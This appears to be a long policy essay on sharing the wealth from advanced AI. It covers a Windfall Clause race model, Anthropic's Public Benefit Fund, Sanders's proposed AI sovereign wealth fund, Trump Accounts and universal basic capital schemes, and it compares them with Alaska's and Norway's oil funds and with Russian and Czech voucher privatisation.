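Bova and colleagues add a Windfall Clause. The winner gives away a fraction τ (tau) of the prize, called the pledge. How much the companies like the causes that receive the money depends on the donation enmity, e_wc. If e_wc is 0.2, they think it 20% as bad as a disaster for the money to go to those causes. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are now:

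- Winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − e_wc) = 1 − τe_wc
- Loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_wc) = 1 − τe_wc − (1 − τ)e

Dividing both payoffs by 1 − τe_wc changes the scale but not anyone's choices. The winner's payoff becomes 1 again, and the loser's becomes 1 minus a new, smaller enmity:

effective enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τe_wc)

Enmity shrinks because companies value the donated part of the prize equally whoever wins, so they race only for the part the winner keeps. If they like the causes as much as having the money themselves, e_wc is 0 and effective enmity is (1 − τ)e, so pledging half the prize halves enmity. If they dislike the causes as much as a disaster, e_wc is 1 and the pledge has no effect. A company's opinion of the causes therefore affects how dangerously it races.

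With e = 0.8, τ = 0.5 and e_wc = 0.2, effective enmity is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.44. If the lead is still 0.3, the results are:

| | No clause | Winner pledges half |
|---|---|---|
| Effective enmity | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Winner's safety | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| Chance of disaster | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.375 | 0.608 |
| Second company's expected payoff | 0.075 | 0.338 |

Even the leader, which is certain to win, does better by promising to give away half the prize, because it is then much more likely to survive and keep the other half. With a pledge of about 68%, the leader could choose full safety. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

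The pledges in this example are much larger than those in the illustrative brackets of O'Keefe and colleagues. Under those brackets, a company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would give away about 10% of them. In the model, that pledge raises the winner's safety from 0.375 to only about 0.41. The overall rate never exceeds 47%, so no profit would produce a pledge of one half. Rates low enough for companies to sign are therefore too low to calm the race much. Bova and colleagues are less worried about the cost and suggest that companies might even pledge the entire windfall while it still seems remote.

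The model also makes joining easier than it would be in practice. In the model, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company risks being the only one to give money away, and each chooses between everyone joining and nobody joining. In reality, one company that refused to sign, perhaps in another country, could prevent the clause from ever taking effect.

Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the promise after learning who is ahead. But this finding covers only companies that are still racing, and the model assumes that the winner pays. O'Keefe and colleagues had already worried that a winner might become powerful enough to interfere with the courts, and OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits without needing that kind of power.

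### What changes for the people inside

The race model treats each company as a single player with a single prize. Its employees can be rich long before that prize arrives.

Anthropic shows how early this can happen. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The company went public at $83 a share in November 2026, and Zinner gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. Shares bought for $1 million in March 2025 would have been worth nearly $16 million at that close, more than the $10 million that some people in Silicon Valley regard as the minimum for escape. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of the seven founders, so each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

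Even if Anthropic had signed a clause with the illustrative brackets at its founding, it would have owed nothing. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate it would make about $7 billion a year, roughly a sixteenth of the profit needed to reach the first paying bracket. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports a pre-tax loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that loss was an accounting effect of the company's rising value, which made its shareholders richer but lowered the profit figure that a Windfall Clause would use.

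Early shareholders, including employees, would get less for their shares if they sold before a windfall, because investors who expected one would pay less for shares in a company that had promised part of it away. At the illustrative rates, the reduction would be small. The company in the 2060 example still keeps more than 90% of its profit, and investors would discount the loss further because the windfall might never come. Salaries wouldn't fall automatically, since companies pay them before calculating their profit.

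A Windfall Clause might even make a position inside a laboratory more attractive. If it protects the company from nationalisation, as O'Keefe and colleagues hope, the company's shares become a safer way to hold wealth. People who want to secure their position before AGI would then have more reason to acquire them.

The clause's effect on recruitment is harder to predict. People who care about the public good might accept lower pay from a company that had signed, but this would mainly reduce the financial reward for those who weren't joining for the money. Someone who only wants to be rich by 2030 could still work for a signatory for a few years, sell their shares and leave.

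### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

The closest real example would pay out much earlier and depends on shares instead of profits. Sultan and Shah reported for Reuters on 18 October 2026 that Anthropic would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board could then give the fund another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not disclosed. The fund could give to charities, pay money directly to "specific populations" or help workers affected by AI. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political contributions.

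Some of the motives that O'Keefe and colleagues described seem to apply to Anthropic's share pledge. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid increasingly negative public reactions to AI and just before a record-breaking share sale. Anthropic also warned investors in its draft prospectus that its structure could produce decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (The Straits Times).

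After the listing, UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cited a TechCrunch report that the fund had received its 5%, nearly 850 million shares worth around $80 billion at about $95 each. The transfer suggests that stockholders approved the plan, although UA.News does not mention a vote. The article gives the baseline as the $83 offer price and the first threshold as about $124.50.

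The later thresholds are less clear. Each step could be 50% of the original $83, so that the second came at $166 and the third at $207.50. Alternatively, the steps could compound, with each threshold 50% above the one before, so that the second came at $186.75 and the third at about $280. If the board approved every increase, the fund would hold:

| Share price compared with $83 | If each step is 50% of $83 | If the steps compound |
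|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 9% | 7% |
| 5 times | 21% | 11% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

If the share price reached ten times the offer price, the company would be worth about $14 trillion. The first reading would then give 18 steps and the second only 5, because the sixth would come at about $945 a share. The difference is worth more than $3.5 trillion. The phrase "above a baseline" fits the first reading better, but under that reading the company would be offering 41% just before selling shares to the public, which would be remarkable. The second reading seems more likely, though that is a guess.

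The board could also refuse every increase, and the fund would then never receive more than its first 5%. A company that had signed a Windfall Clause would have no such choice. The company would also owe the money to an outside distributor that could sue, whereas Anthropic wholly owns its fund.

Whether the fund grows therefore depends on who chooses the directors. Zinner explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that Anthropic set up to protect its mission, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders control 50.1% of that vote. Citizens who might receive payments from the fund have no vote as beneficiaries.

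The fund slightly reduces the prize for someone thinking of joining Anthropic. Once it starts giving away or selling its shares, other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company, and the first 5% should leave them with about 5% less than they would otherwise have had. In the simple contest model, that would reduce the effort people put into getting in by about 5%. The fund would do little to reduce people's fear of losing, because nobody outside the company yet knows whether they will receive anything from it.

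Employees have made larger promises. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and about half of its staff take part in a scheme that matches their donations of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic said these pledges and the fund would together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. UA.News reports TechCrunch's estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company may add about $53 billion. This suggests that many people at the company are not simply trying to keep as much as they can, although giving shares away is easier for people whose remaining shares have already made them rich.

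## What would a national AI wealth fund own, and who would run it?

Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund, so Anthropic's directors decide how large the fund becomes and who benefits. A national AI wealth fund would put those decisions in public hands, and the government could either send people the income from its shares or spend it on public services. The two funds politicians cite most often, Alaska's and Norway's, began with oil money.

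### Cheques in Alaska, public services in Norway

Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund since 1976. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the fund and forbids legislators to spend the principal, though they may spend the earnings. A state-owned corporation invests the money around the world in shares, bonds and property. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, values the fund at $91 billion. Since 1982 the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend, which passed $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. The fund also helps to finance the state budget, so legislators have to weigh the dividend against other spending, and they have often cut it.

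Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion. The state fills it with a 78% tax on oil companies' profits, the income from its own stakes in oil fields, and dividends from Equinor, the oil company it controls. The central bank invests the money in thousands of companies, all outside Norway. The government moves money from the fund into its ordinary budget instead of paying it directly to citizens. Over time, it tries to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it puts at 3% a year. That comes to about $60 billion a year, or more than $10,000 of public spending for each Norwegian.

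Someone deciding whether they can afford to drop out of the race for position could put a value on a cheque more easily than on a better-funded hospital. But the hospital might protect them better, since $1,200 would cover little of the cost of a serious illness.

Neither fund tries to run the companies it invests in. Norway's fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, votes at shareholder meetings and refuses to hold some companies on ethical grounds. The Hoover Institution says it is widely regarded as the best-governed fund of its kind, yet Norwegian politicians still argue about which companies it should exclude and how it should vote. Canada gives politicians less control over its national pension fund. The fund's board, rather than elected officials, appoints the managers and sets investment policy, and changing the fund's governing law requires broad agreement between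 the provinces and the federal government.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would require every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to give the fund half its equity. The bill covers AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, and the fund would take half of the AI business.

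The companies would have to create new shares for the fund. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, halving every existing investor's percentage. Because the government would pay nothing for the new shares, each investor's holding would also lose half its value. Whenever the company issued more shares later, it would have to give the fund an equal number to keep the public stake at 50%.

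Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. Most of that would have to come from companies such as chipmakers and cloud providers, because half of Anthropic was worth only about $800 billion after its listing.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and its members would include experts in labour, AI safety, privacy, public safety and managing large funds. The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors to every company's board. American Action Forum reports that these directors would have to pursue the commission's goals, such as worker welfare and public safety,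 even against the company's financial interests, and that shareholders could not sue them for it.

The commission would hold exactly half the votes, so it could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. That fits Sanders's stated aim of giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no", as reported in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). American Action Forum objects that the commission would have directors at every competing company. American law normally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors, because the companies might coordinate. The bill would forbid the commission to use its votes for such coordination, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors share the same goals. Weaker competition would hurt customers, but it might also slow the race between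 companies, which people worried about safety would welcome.

The fund would pay out 5% of its average market value each year, initially as direct payments of about $1,000 a person and later also through health care, education and housing. This would combine the Alaskan and Norwegian approaches. But the bill forbids the fund to sell its shares. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

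The fund could be worth trillions of dollars and still have very little to hand out. Paying out 5 per cent of $7 trillion each year would take $350 billion in dividends. Because a company pays the same dividend on every share, the private owners of the other half would have to receive another $350 billion. The companies would therefore need to pay out $700 billion a year, nearly three times the combined 2025 after-tax profits of Apple and Alphabet. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic was making about $7 billion a year.

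The commission could press companies to pay dividends instead of building data centres, which would slow the companies down. Or Congress could let the fund sell shares, as Alaska's and Norway's funds can, but the fund would lose votes. If it received no dividends, sold 5% of its holding every year and gained no new shares, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. So the bill's two aims, income and control, conflict until the companies become very profitable.

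Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control the next one, so Sanders could reintroduce his plan to a friendlier Congress, although Trump could still veto it. Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a fund.

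### OpenAI's fund and the offer of 5%

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that presents the paper, describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 outside projects to test and build on those ideas.

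The press has reported a more concrete version. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI may give the government 5% of the company, and adds that OpenAI hopes other laboratories will give a similar stake. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes an offer of 1% to 5%, at no cost to taxpayers, and reports that OpenAI had been discussing the plan with White House officials for more than a year. The Fulcrum estimates that the fund would hold around $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta also gave 5%. Sanders expects to collect roughly nine times that amount.

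Households might receive their part through Trump accounts, the investment accounts the government is opening for children, or in some other way. A source told Axios the talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic has since put 5% of its shares into its own fund, so a national fund would have to persuade the company to redirect those shares or give up another 5%.

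### Stakes the American government already holds

President Donald Trump proposed an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. When the White House realised that it would need Congress to create one, it began acquiring stakes in companies one deal at a time, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. Cato, a think tank that opposes the practice, counts 41 companies. The government had completed its deals with 15 and partly completed four more, and the other 22 had only been announced.

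The largest deal is with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake, using grants and other support it had already awarded but not paid. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* notes that the stake is passive, with no board seat or governance rights. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions.

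In June 2026 Trump told reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" to the American public, which would become "a partner". Schena reports that Vice President JD Vance indicated that month that the White House supported government ownership of AI stock. By early December the administration was considering a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Trump had said in a television interview that he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

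None of this yet amounts to a fund for citizens. Income from the existing stakes goes to the government with no specified use, and Schena sees no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* quotes Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying the portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

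| | Source of the shares | Who votes them | Who gets the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's fund | Purchases with oil revenue | The fund's managers | Residents and the state budget |
| Norway's fund | Purchases with oil revenue | The central bank | The state budget |
| Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company | A public commission | The public, through payments and services |
| Altman's 5% idea | Gifts from AI companies | Not settled | Households |
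| Trump's existing stakes | Separate deals with companies | Nobody in Intel's case; a veto at U.S. Steel | The Treasury |

### A gift, a levy or a few new shares each year

A gift is the quickest way to start a fund because no company has to be forced to contribute. But the fund gets only what donors choose to give, and a company founded next year may give nothing. A levy can raise far more at once, but one imposed only once would miss every later company. That is why Sanders's "one-time" tax would apply to each new firm when it reached $200 million in sales.

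Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, favours a yearly issue of new shares to the public. Altman made a similar proposal in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He wanted large companies to pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. Suppose that a company with 100 shares gives the fund 2.5 new ones in the first year and increases the total by 2.5% every year after that. If the fund never sells, its stake after t years is

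1 − 1 / 1.025^t

This would give the public about 12% of the companies after 5 years, 22% after 10 and 50% after 28. Existing shareholders would hardly notice any single year's issue, and new companies would join automatically. The drawback is that the stake would grow slowly. If AGI arrived in five years, the public would own at most an eighth of the companies, so people worried about being left behind would have to trust governments to keep collecting shares after AGI.

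A fund also has to last, and Hill and Menke propose a permanent one that renews itself. In general, a fund can do this by spending less than it earns. If its investments return 7% a year and it pays out 4%, the remaining 3% buys more assets, and the fund grows without new gifts or taxes. An AI fund would need some of that money to maintain its percentage of each company, because AI companies often issue new shares to pay staff and raise cash. If a company increased its share count by 5% a year and the fund bought none of the new shares, the fund's percentage would halve in about 14 years.

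### Whether the public has a claim

Oil is a weak precedent in one respect. Alaska and Norway own most of their oil before anyone pumps it, so a company that extracts it is taking public property, whereas private investors paid for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, replies that AI companies also used a public resource: the books, songs, computer code and conversations on which they trained their models. He quotes Altman describing this material as humanity's "collective experience, knowledge". This is a good argument for paying somebody, but it doesn't show that the payment should be half the company. Copying a book, unlike pumping oil, also doesn't use up the resource. The people who wrote the material have the strongest claim, and most of them are not American.

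Sanders may not need the argument, because governments tax wages without claiming to own anyone's labour, and Norway gets much of its oil money from a tax on profits. American courts might accept a levy of half a company's shares as a tax, or they might treat it as a seizure of property for which the Constitution requires compensation. Gifts of shares would avoid that problem.

### When AI shares fall

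The government's stake in Intel peaked at $61 billion. A selloff then cut it to roughly $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint. A fund that held only AI companies could lose a third of its value just as quickly. Prospect warns that the public might be accepting a share of "wildly expensive businesses that are spending billions to collect millions". Invesco's *AI in Sovereign Investing*, which draws on interviews at 90 sovereign wealth funds and 54 central banks, reports that the wealth funds see market concentration as the biggest risk of investing in AI.

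Sanders's office answers that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The government would have no purchase price to lose, because it would not have paid for the shares. But if the shares fell by a third and stayed there, payments fixed at 5% of the fund's value would eventually fall by a third too. Anyone who had turned down a well-paid job because of those payments would then receive less than they had counted on.

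A better argument for concentrating the fund in AI shares is that they would insure people against losing their jobs to AI. People need the fund most if AI replaces their work, which is also when AI companies are likely to be most valuable. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but people will still have their wages. A fund spread across the whole economy would pay out more evenly and insure people less well.

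The insurance fails if AI succeeds but the profits go to companies the fund doesn't own, such as foreign rivals, or to the owners of land and energy. Competition might also push the price of AI so low that customers get nearly all the benefit. Sanders's wide definition of an AI company covers some of these cases, since it includes robotics and data centres. A fund could cover more of them by holding AI shares alongside a broad index of the world's companies.

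### Whether investors and companies would leave

Critics told The Center Square that Sanders's levy would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. An investor in a young company who wants to own 10% of it once it is large would have to buy 20% today, because the levy would halve their stake. Founders would have to give up twice as much of the company to raise the same money, and some investors would put their money elsewhere. The levy would also take full effect at a single threshold, so a company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $200 million would owe half its equity.

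Economists often defend a surprise tax on existing wealth by arguing that people can't change what they have already built. Sanders's levy would have that advantage only on the first day, because every later founder would expect it.

Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and still attracts drilling, partly because oil fields cannot move. It also lets companies deduct their investments and refunds part of their losses, so the state bears most of the cost and takes most of the profit. Sanders's fund would take half the profit without paying for any of the data centres.

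To stop companies from leaving, the bill would keep taxing a firm that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. That would make it hard for an established laboratory to avoid the tax by moving, but it would not affect a company founded in London or Singapore. A yearly issue of 2.5% would give founders much less reason to start abroad, and a gift of 5% would give them almost none.

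### What the donors might get

OpenAI's offer came while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in those decisions. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" to win favour than a way to share benefits with the public, and other investors called it a PR stunt.

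The offer could make financial sense even if it won little favour. Giving up 5% of a company costs a tenth as much as a 50% levy, so the gift would pay for itself if it made such a levy more than 10 percentage points less likely. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggested that a Windfall Clause might discourage governments from seizing a company.

Shares given to win favour pay the same dividends as any others, but the public would lose if the government was lenient with the companies in return. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that any large public stake, including one taken by force, would give the government a reason to remove regulations and protect the companies' value. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes and think critics overlook their "civic dividends".

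Congress could reduce the danger by requiring companies to give their shares permanently and without conditions, and by putting the shares under a body as independent as the board of Canada's pension fund. A company could not then threaten to take its shares back, and the officials who regulated it would not manage them. Those officials would still know that a strict decision could lower the value of shares that millions of voters owned.

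### People in other countries

Sanders bases the public's claim on the knowledge of all humanity, but his fund would pay only people in America. Sharing the same $350 billion a year with everyone on Earth would cut the payment from about $1,000 a person to about $43, and a senator would be unlikely to win an election by proposing that.

Other countries can set up their own funds. Schena lists Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among those that have begun to plan AI-focused sovereign wealth funds. A country does not need an AI laboratory at home, because it can buy shares in listed companies abroad. Norway's fund already has large holdings in American technology firms. But a poor country whose workers might lose their jobs to American AI has little money to invest, and it cannot tax the company whose AI replaces those workers.

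Proposals for a global fund are meant to fill that gap. Bostrom originally proposed sharing profits above the ceiling with all of humanity, and O'Keefe and colleagues sketched worldwide distributors for the same purpose. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit organisation, is working towards a global safety net for people who lose their livelihoods to AI. Companies could fund a global fund through donations, or each national fund could contribute part of its income. If Sanders's fund contributed a tenth of its income, each person outside the United States would get about $4.50 a year.

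A treaty could make the payments compulsory. There is a small precedent in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires countries that extract oil or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore to share up to 7% of the value of production with other countries, with exemptions for some developing ones. The United States has never joined it. An AI treaty would need the agreement of the few governments that host the leading companies, and they would have the most to lose from it. The governments would also have to agree on how to divide the voting rights on the shares, since one vote per country would put different governments in charge than one vote per dollar contributed.

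Eligibility matters inside the laboratories too, because many of their researchers come from abroad. OpenAI has written of a stake for "every citizen", while Sanders's office promises payments to everyone in America. OpenAI's wording would exclude a researcher in San Francisco on a temporary visa. That would give the researcher a new reason to seek citizenship, and leave them with as much reason as before to get rich quickly.

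## What if each citizen were given capital directly?

Under Sanders's bill a commission would hold the shares, and citizens would receive whatever it paid out. Universal basic capital would instead put assets in citizens' own names. One version, the Trump Account for children, is already American law. Most of the others exist only as essays or promises, and they differ on when people could use the money and whether they could sell the assets.

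### An account in your own name

Suppose a government has $10,000 worth of shares for every citizen. It can keep them in one fund or put them in personal accounts. If both pay out 4% a year, everyone gets $400 in the first year, but only account holders own their shares. A legislature can shrink a fund's payments in an ordinary budget, as Alaska's has often done, but it would have to take property from millions of named people to empty their accounts. Account holders can look up their balances on a phone, which may reassure people who would never read a national fund's annual report.

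Ownership does not necessarily bring a vote. Most of the plans put the money in index funds, which hold shares in many companies in proportion to each company's size, and the firm that manages the fund normally casts the votes. People can also lose an account in ways they could not lose a claim on a common fund. They can sell it, pledge it to a lender, lose it to a fraudster or never find out that it exists.

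Britain's Child Trust Fund shows that putting capital in people's own names can protect what they have already received, but not future grants. Berggruen and Gardels report in *Universal Basic Capital* that the scheme opened 6.3 million accounts for children. By April 2023 the accounts were worth £9 billion, including £2 billion contributed by the government. A new government closed the scheme in 2011 to save money. Children who already had accounts kept them, but children born later got nothing. Years afterwards, hundreds of thousands of young adults still had not claimed their accounts.

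### Where the capital would come from

The American Equity Fund that Altman proposed in his 2021 essay would pay dollars and shares into every adult citizen's personal account each year. The shares would come from the yearly levy of 2.5% on large companies, and the dollars from a 2.5% tax on privately held land. People could do anything with what they received. But courts would not enforce a deal to sell or borrow against future distributions, so someone who sold everything in 2030 would still get a new distribution in 2031.

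The Berggruen Institute, a Californian think tank, has done most to promote the term "universal basic capital". Its founder Nicolas Berggruen and his co-author Nathan Gardels want a wealth fund in which every citizen has an individual account. They admire Australia's superannuation system, in which employers and employees have built up $4.2 trillion of retirement savings. It is an awkward model for a world without jobs, since people stop paying in when they stop earning. Berggruen and Gardels accept that such a fund would need another source of money, and that savings incentives do little for the half of Americans who have less than $500 put by. They suggest several ways for a government to start the accounts:

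- A tax on data. Consultants worked out for the institute what California could raise from a 1% tax on the data-dependent revenue of large companies, such as targeted advertising. On 2021 figures it came to $434 million a year, or about $11 per Californian.
- Shares instead of tax. Technology companies could contribute equity to the fund, though nobody has modelled how much.
- Loans. Advisers to the Trump Account programme have discussed lending each child $1,000 and taking it back after 18 years without interest. At a return of 7% a year the account would reach about $3,380, and the child would keep $2,380. The government would get its money back, apart from what inflation had eaten. If the market did badly, somebody would have to absorb the loss.

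In *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, published in *Noema*, the magazine he edits, Gardels describes a more ambitious plan that came out of a meeting with Silicon Valley executives. Under the plan, every listed company above a certain size would give a national fund shares worth 2% of its value each year. If the companies issued new shares for this and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 9% of these companies after 5 years and a third after 20.

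Each adult would get what Gardels calls a synthetic security, an account whose value follows the whole stock market, rather than those shares themselves. They would have to leave it untouched for at least 20 years and vote regularly. The plan leaves open what happens to someone who votes for 15 years and then stops.

### Trump Accounts

In 2025, Congress created Trump Accounts, which are retirement accounts for children. Each account is in the child's name, and a parent or guardian is in charge of it until the child turns 18, according to the government's investor-education page, *Trump Accounts*. The Treasury finished enrolling every eligible child on 1 October 2026.

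The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026) sets out the rules. The money must go into a cheap index fund of American shares, and nobody can withdraw it before the year the child turns 18. After that the holder can withdraw it for any purpose, but pays income tax on most of it and a further 10% on withdrawals before age 59½. The 10% does not apply to some uses, including higher education, up to $10,000 for a first home and up to $1,000 a year for emergencies. Relatives and employers can together add $5,000 a year.

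The government adds $1,000 to the Trump Accounts of citizens born between 2025 and 2028, but only if an adult asks for it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (2026) cites White House figures showing that, by early October, $4.5 billion had been deposited in nearly 70 million accounts, or about $64 each. The Treasury had put in $1.3 billion, enough for 1.3 million babies, or roughly a fifth of those born since the start of 2025, though more parents may have asked since. The programme reported more than $9 billion by late November, but this included pledges that donors might not yet have paid.

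So giving every child an account doesn't give every child capital. A family that contributes the maximum for 18 years will put in $90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump Accounts* (2026). A child with only the government's $1,000 might have between $3,000 and $13,800 by then, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Investing in America's Next Generation*. The higher figure would require a return of almost 16% a year.

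### Plans for adults

Most people worried about being left behind are too old for a Trump Account. The White House floated a version for adults in July (Datoc, 2026, *White House floats Trump Accounts for 'grown-ups'*). In October the investor Brad Gerstner, who had championed the children's accounts, said he wanted to open them to everyone under 40, which would add about 100 million people. Trump had something separate in mind for adults, according to Townhall's *Trump Accounts Could Be Coming to Millions More Americans* (2026). He had also promised adults $5,000 cheques if Republicans kept both houses of Congress, but they did not keep both.

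Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, then said he would lead legislation to extend Trump Accounts to people under 40 (Mion, 2026, *GOP senator unveils plan to expand Trump Accounts to people under 40*). He does not seem to have introduced a bill, and he will need Democratic votes in the next Congress. He might get some, since California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, has encouraged people to sign up for the children's version.

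The investor Sarah Cannon has a more detailed plan for adults. *Innovation Accounts* (Cannon, 2026) proposes putting $1,000 or $5,000 per person into an index of technology shares. People could cash out their gains at intervals, perhaps every two years. At $1,000 each, covering all adults would cost about $270 billion, and leaving out households with more than $500,000 of wealth would cut that to $190 billion. She suggests that donors who got rich from AI could pay for a pilot with a million accounts.

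Cannon also considers limiting the accounts to people in industries where unemployment has reached one and a half times its ten-year average. That would save money, but workers would get the shares only after the layoffs had begun, when much of the rise in technology shares might be over, and would then have to wait for gains they could withdraw. It would also exclude graduates who never got a first job in the industry.

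California has only studied the idea. In May 2026 the California Governor's Office (2026) announced that Newsom had ordered the state to explore "universal basic capital concepts". The order itself, *Executive Order N-6-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), does not use that phrase and gives agencies three narrower tasks. Agencies had until mid-November to review severance for displaced workers, including payment in shares. They had until 15 October to suggest ways of steering AI towards the public good, possibly by directing part of AI companies' revenue to useful projects that the market neglects. They must also look, with no deadline, for ways to help more workers own the companies they work for.

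None of this would give every Californian an asset, and the order, by its own terms, creates no enforceable rights. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the order lacks the force of law. The state does not seem to have published the reviews of severance and AI revenue. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide what to do with the reviews.

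### One share of SpaceX for every child

The day after Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, Elon Musk wrote on X that in 2027 he would give "every kid in America" one of his shares in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, and that this would be "the first of many". CNN estimates the cost at about $10.7 billion, based on 73 million children and a share price of $146. Together the children would own about 0.5% of the company.

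Musk made this promise in a post on X, which nobody can enforce. CNN reports that in 2021 he offered the World Food Programme $6 billion if it could show how the money would solve world hunger, and that he does not appear to have donated it. He may well keep this promise, which *Mother Jones* estimates would cost him less than 2% of his wealth. But families can't plan around further shares without knowing how many they would get or when.

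Trump said the shares would arrive through Trump Accounts, and the Treasury has changed its rules so that wealthy donors can give shares in individual companies. It is unclear how this fits the statute, reproduced in the Bradford Tax Institute's *IRC Section 530A*, which lets the accounts invest only in approved funds until the year the child turns 18. If an account had to sell its share and buy an index fund, the child would have about $146 in the American stock market and no stake in SpaceX.

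### What happened when people could sell

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, hand it to an investment fund or sell it to anyone for cash. Prices were rising several-fold each year, many families needed money at once, and hardly anybody knew what a share in a Soviet factory would be worth. Millions of people sold their vouchers, and others gave theirs to funds that later collapsed or disappeared.

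Besides issuing vouchers, the Russian programme let managers and workers buy a majority of their own company on favourable terms, and most companies chose that route. By 1994 insiders held around two thirds of the typical privatised firm, and managers later bought out many of the workers. The most famous fortunes came largely from a separate scheme in 1995. Banks lent the government money against shares in some of the biggest oil and metals companies, and got the shares cheaply when the government did not repay. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented that.

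The Czechs had more protection against selling too early. In two rounds between 1992 and 1994, the first shared with Slovakia, adults paid about a week's wages for a booklet of points. They could use the points to bid for shares but could not sell the points. Investment funds advertised for people to exchange their points for shares in the funds. One group, Harvard Capital and Consulting, which was unrelated to the university, promised people ten times the price of their booklet. Around 70% of the points in the first round went to funds. Some fund managers then sold valuable assets cheaply to businesses they controlled, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. Many citizens still owned their fund shares, but the assets backing those shares shrank.

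If sales had been banned, Russians would have kept their vouchers a little longer, but a ban would not have protected the Czechs whose managers stole from them. A locked account therefore also needs an honest manager and a regulator who checks what the manager does.

If people can sell the capital they are given, buying it from them becomes one more way to get ahead before AGI. For example, if a country divides half of all capital equally and people then sell 60% of what they received and spend the money, only 20% of all capital is still equally shared.

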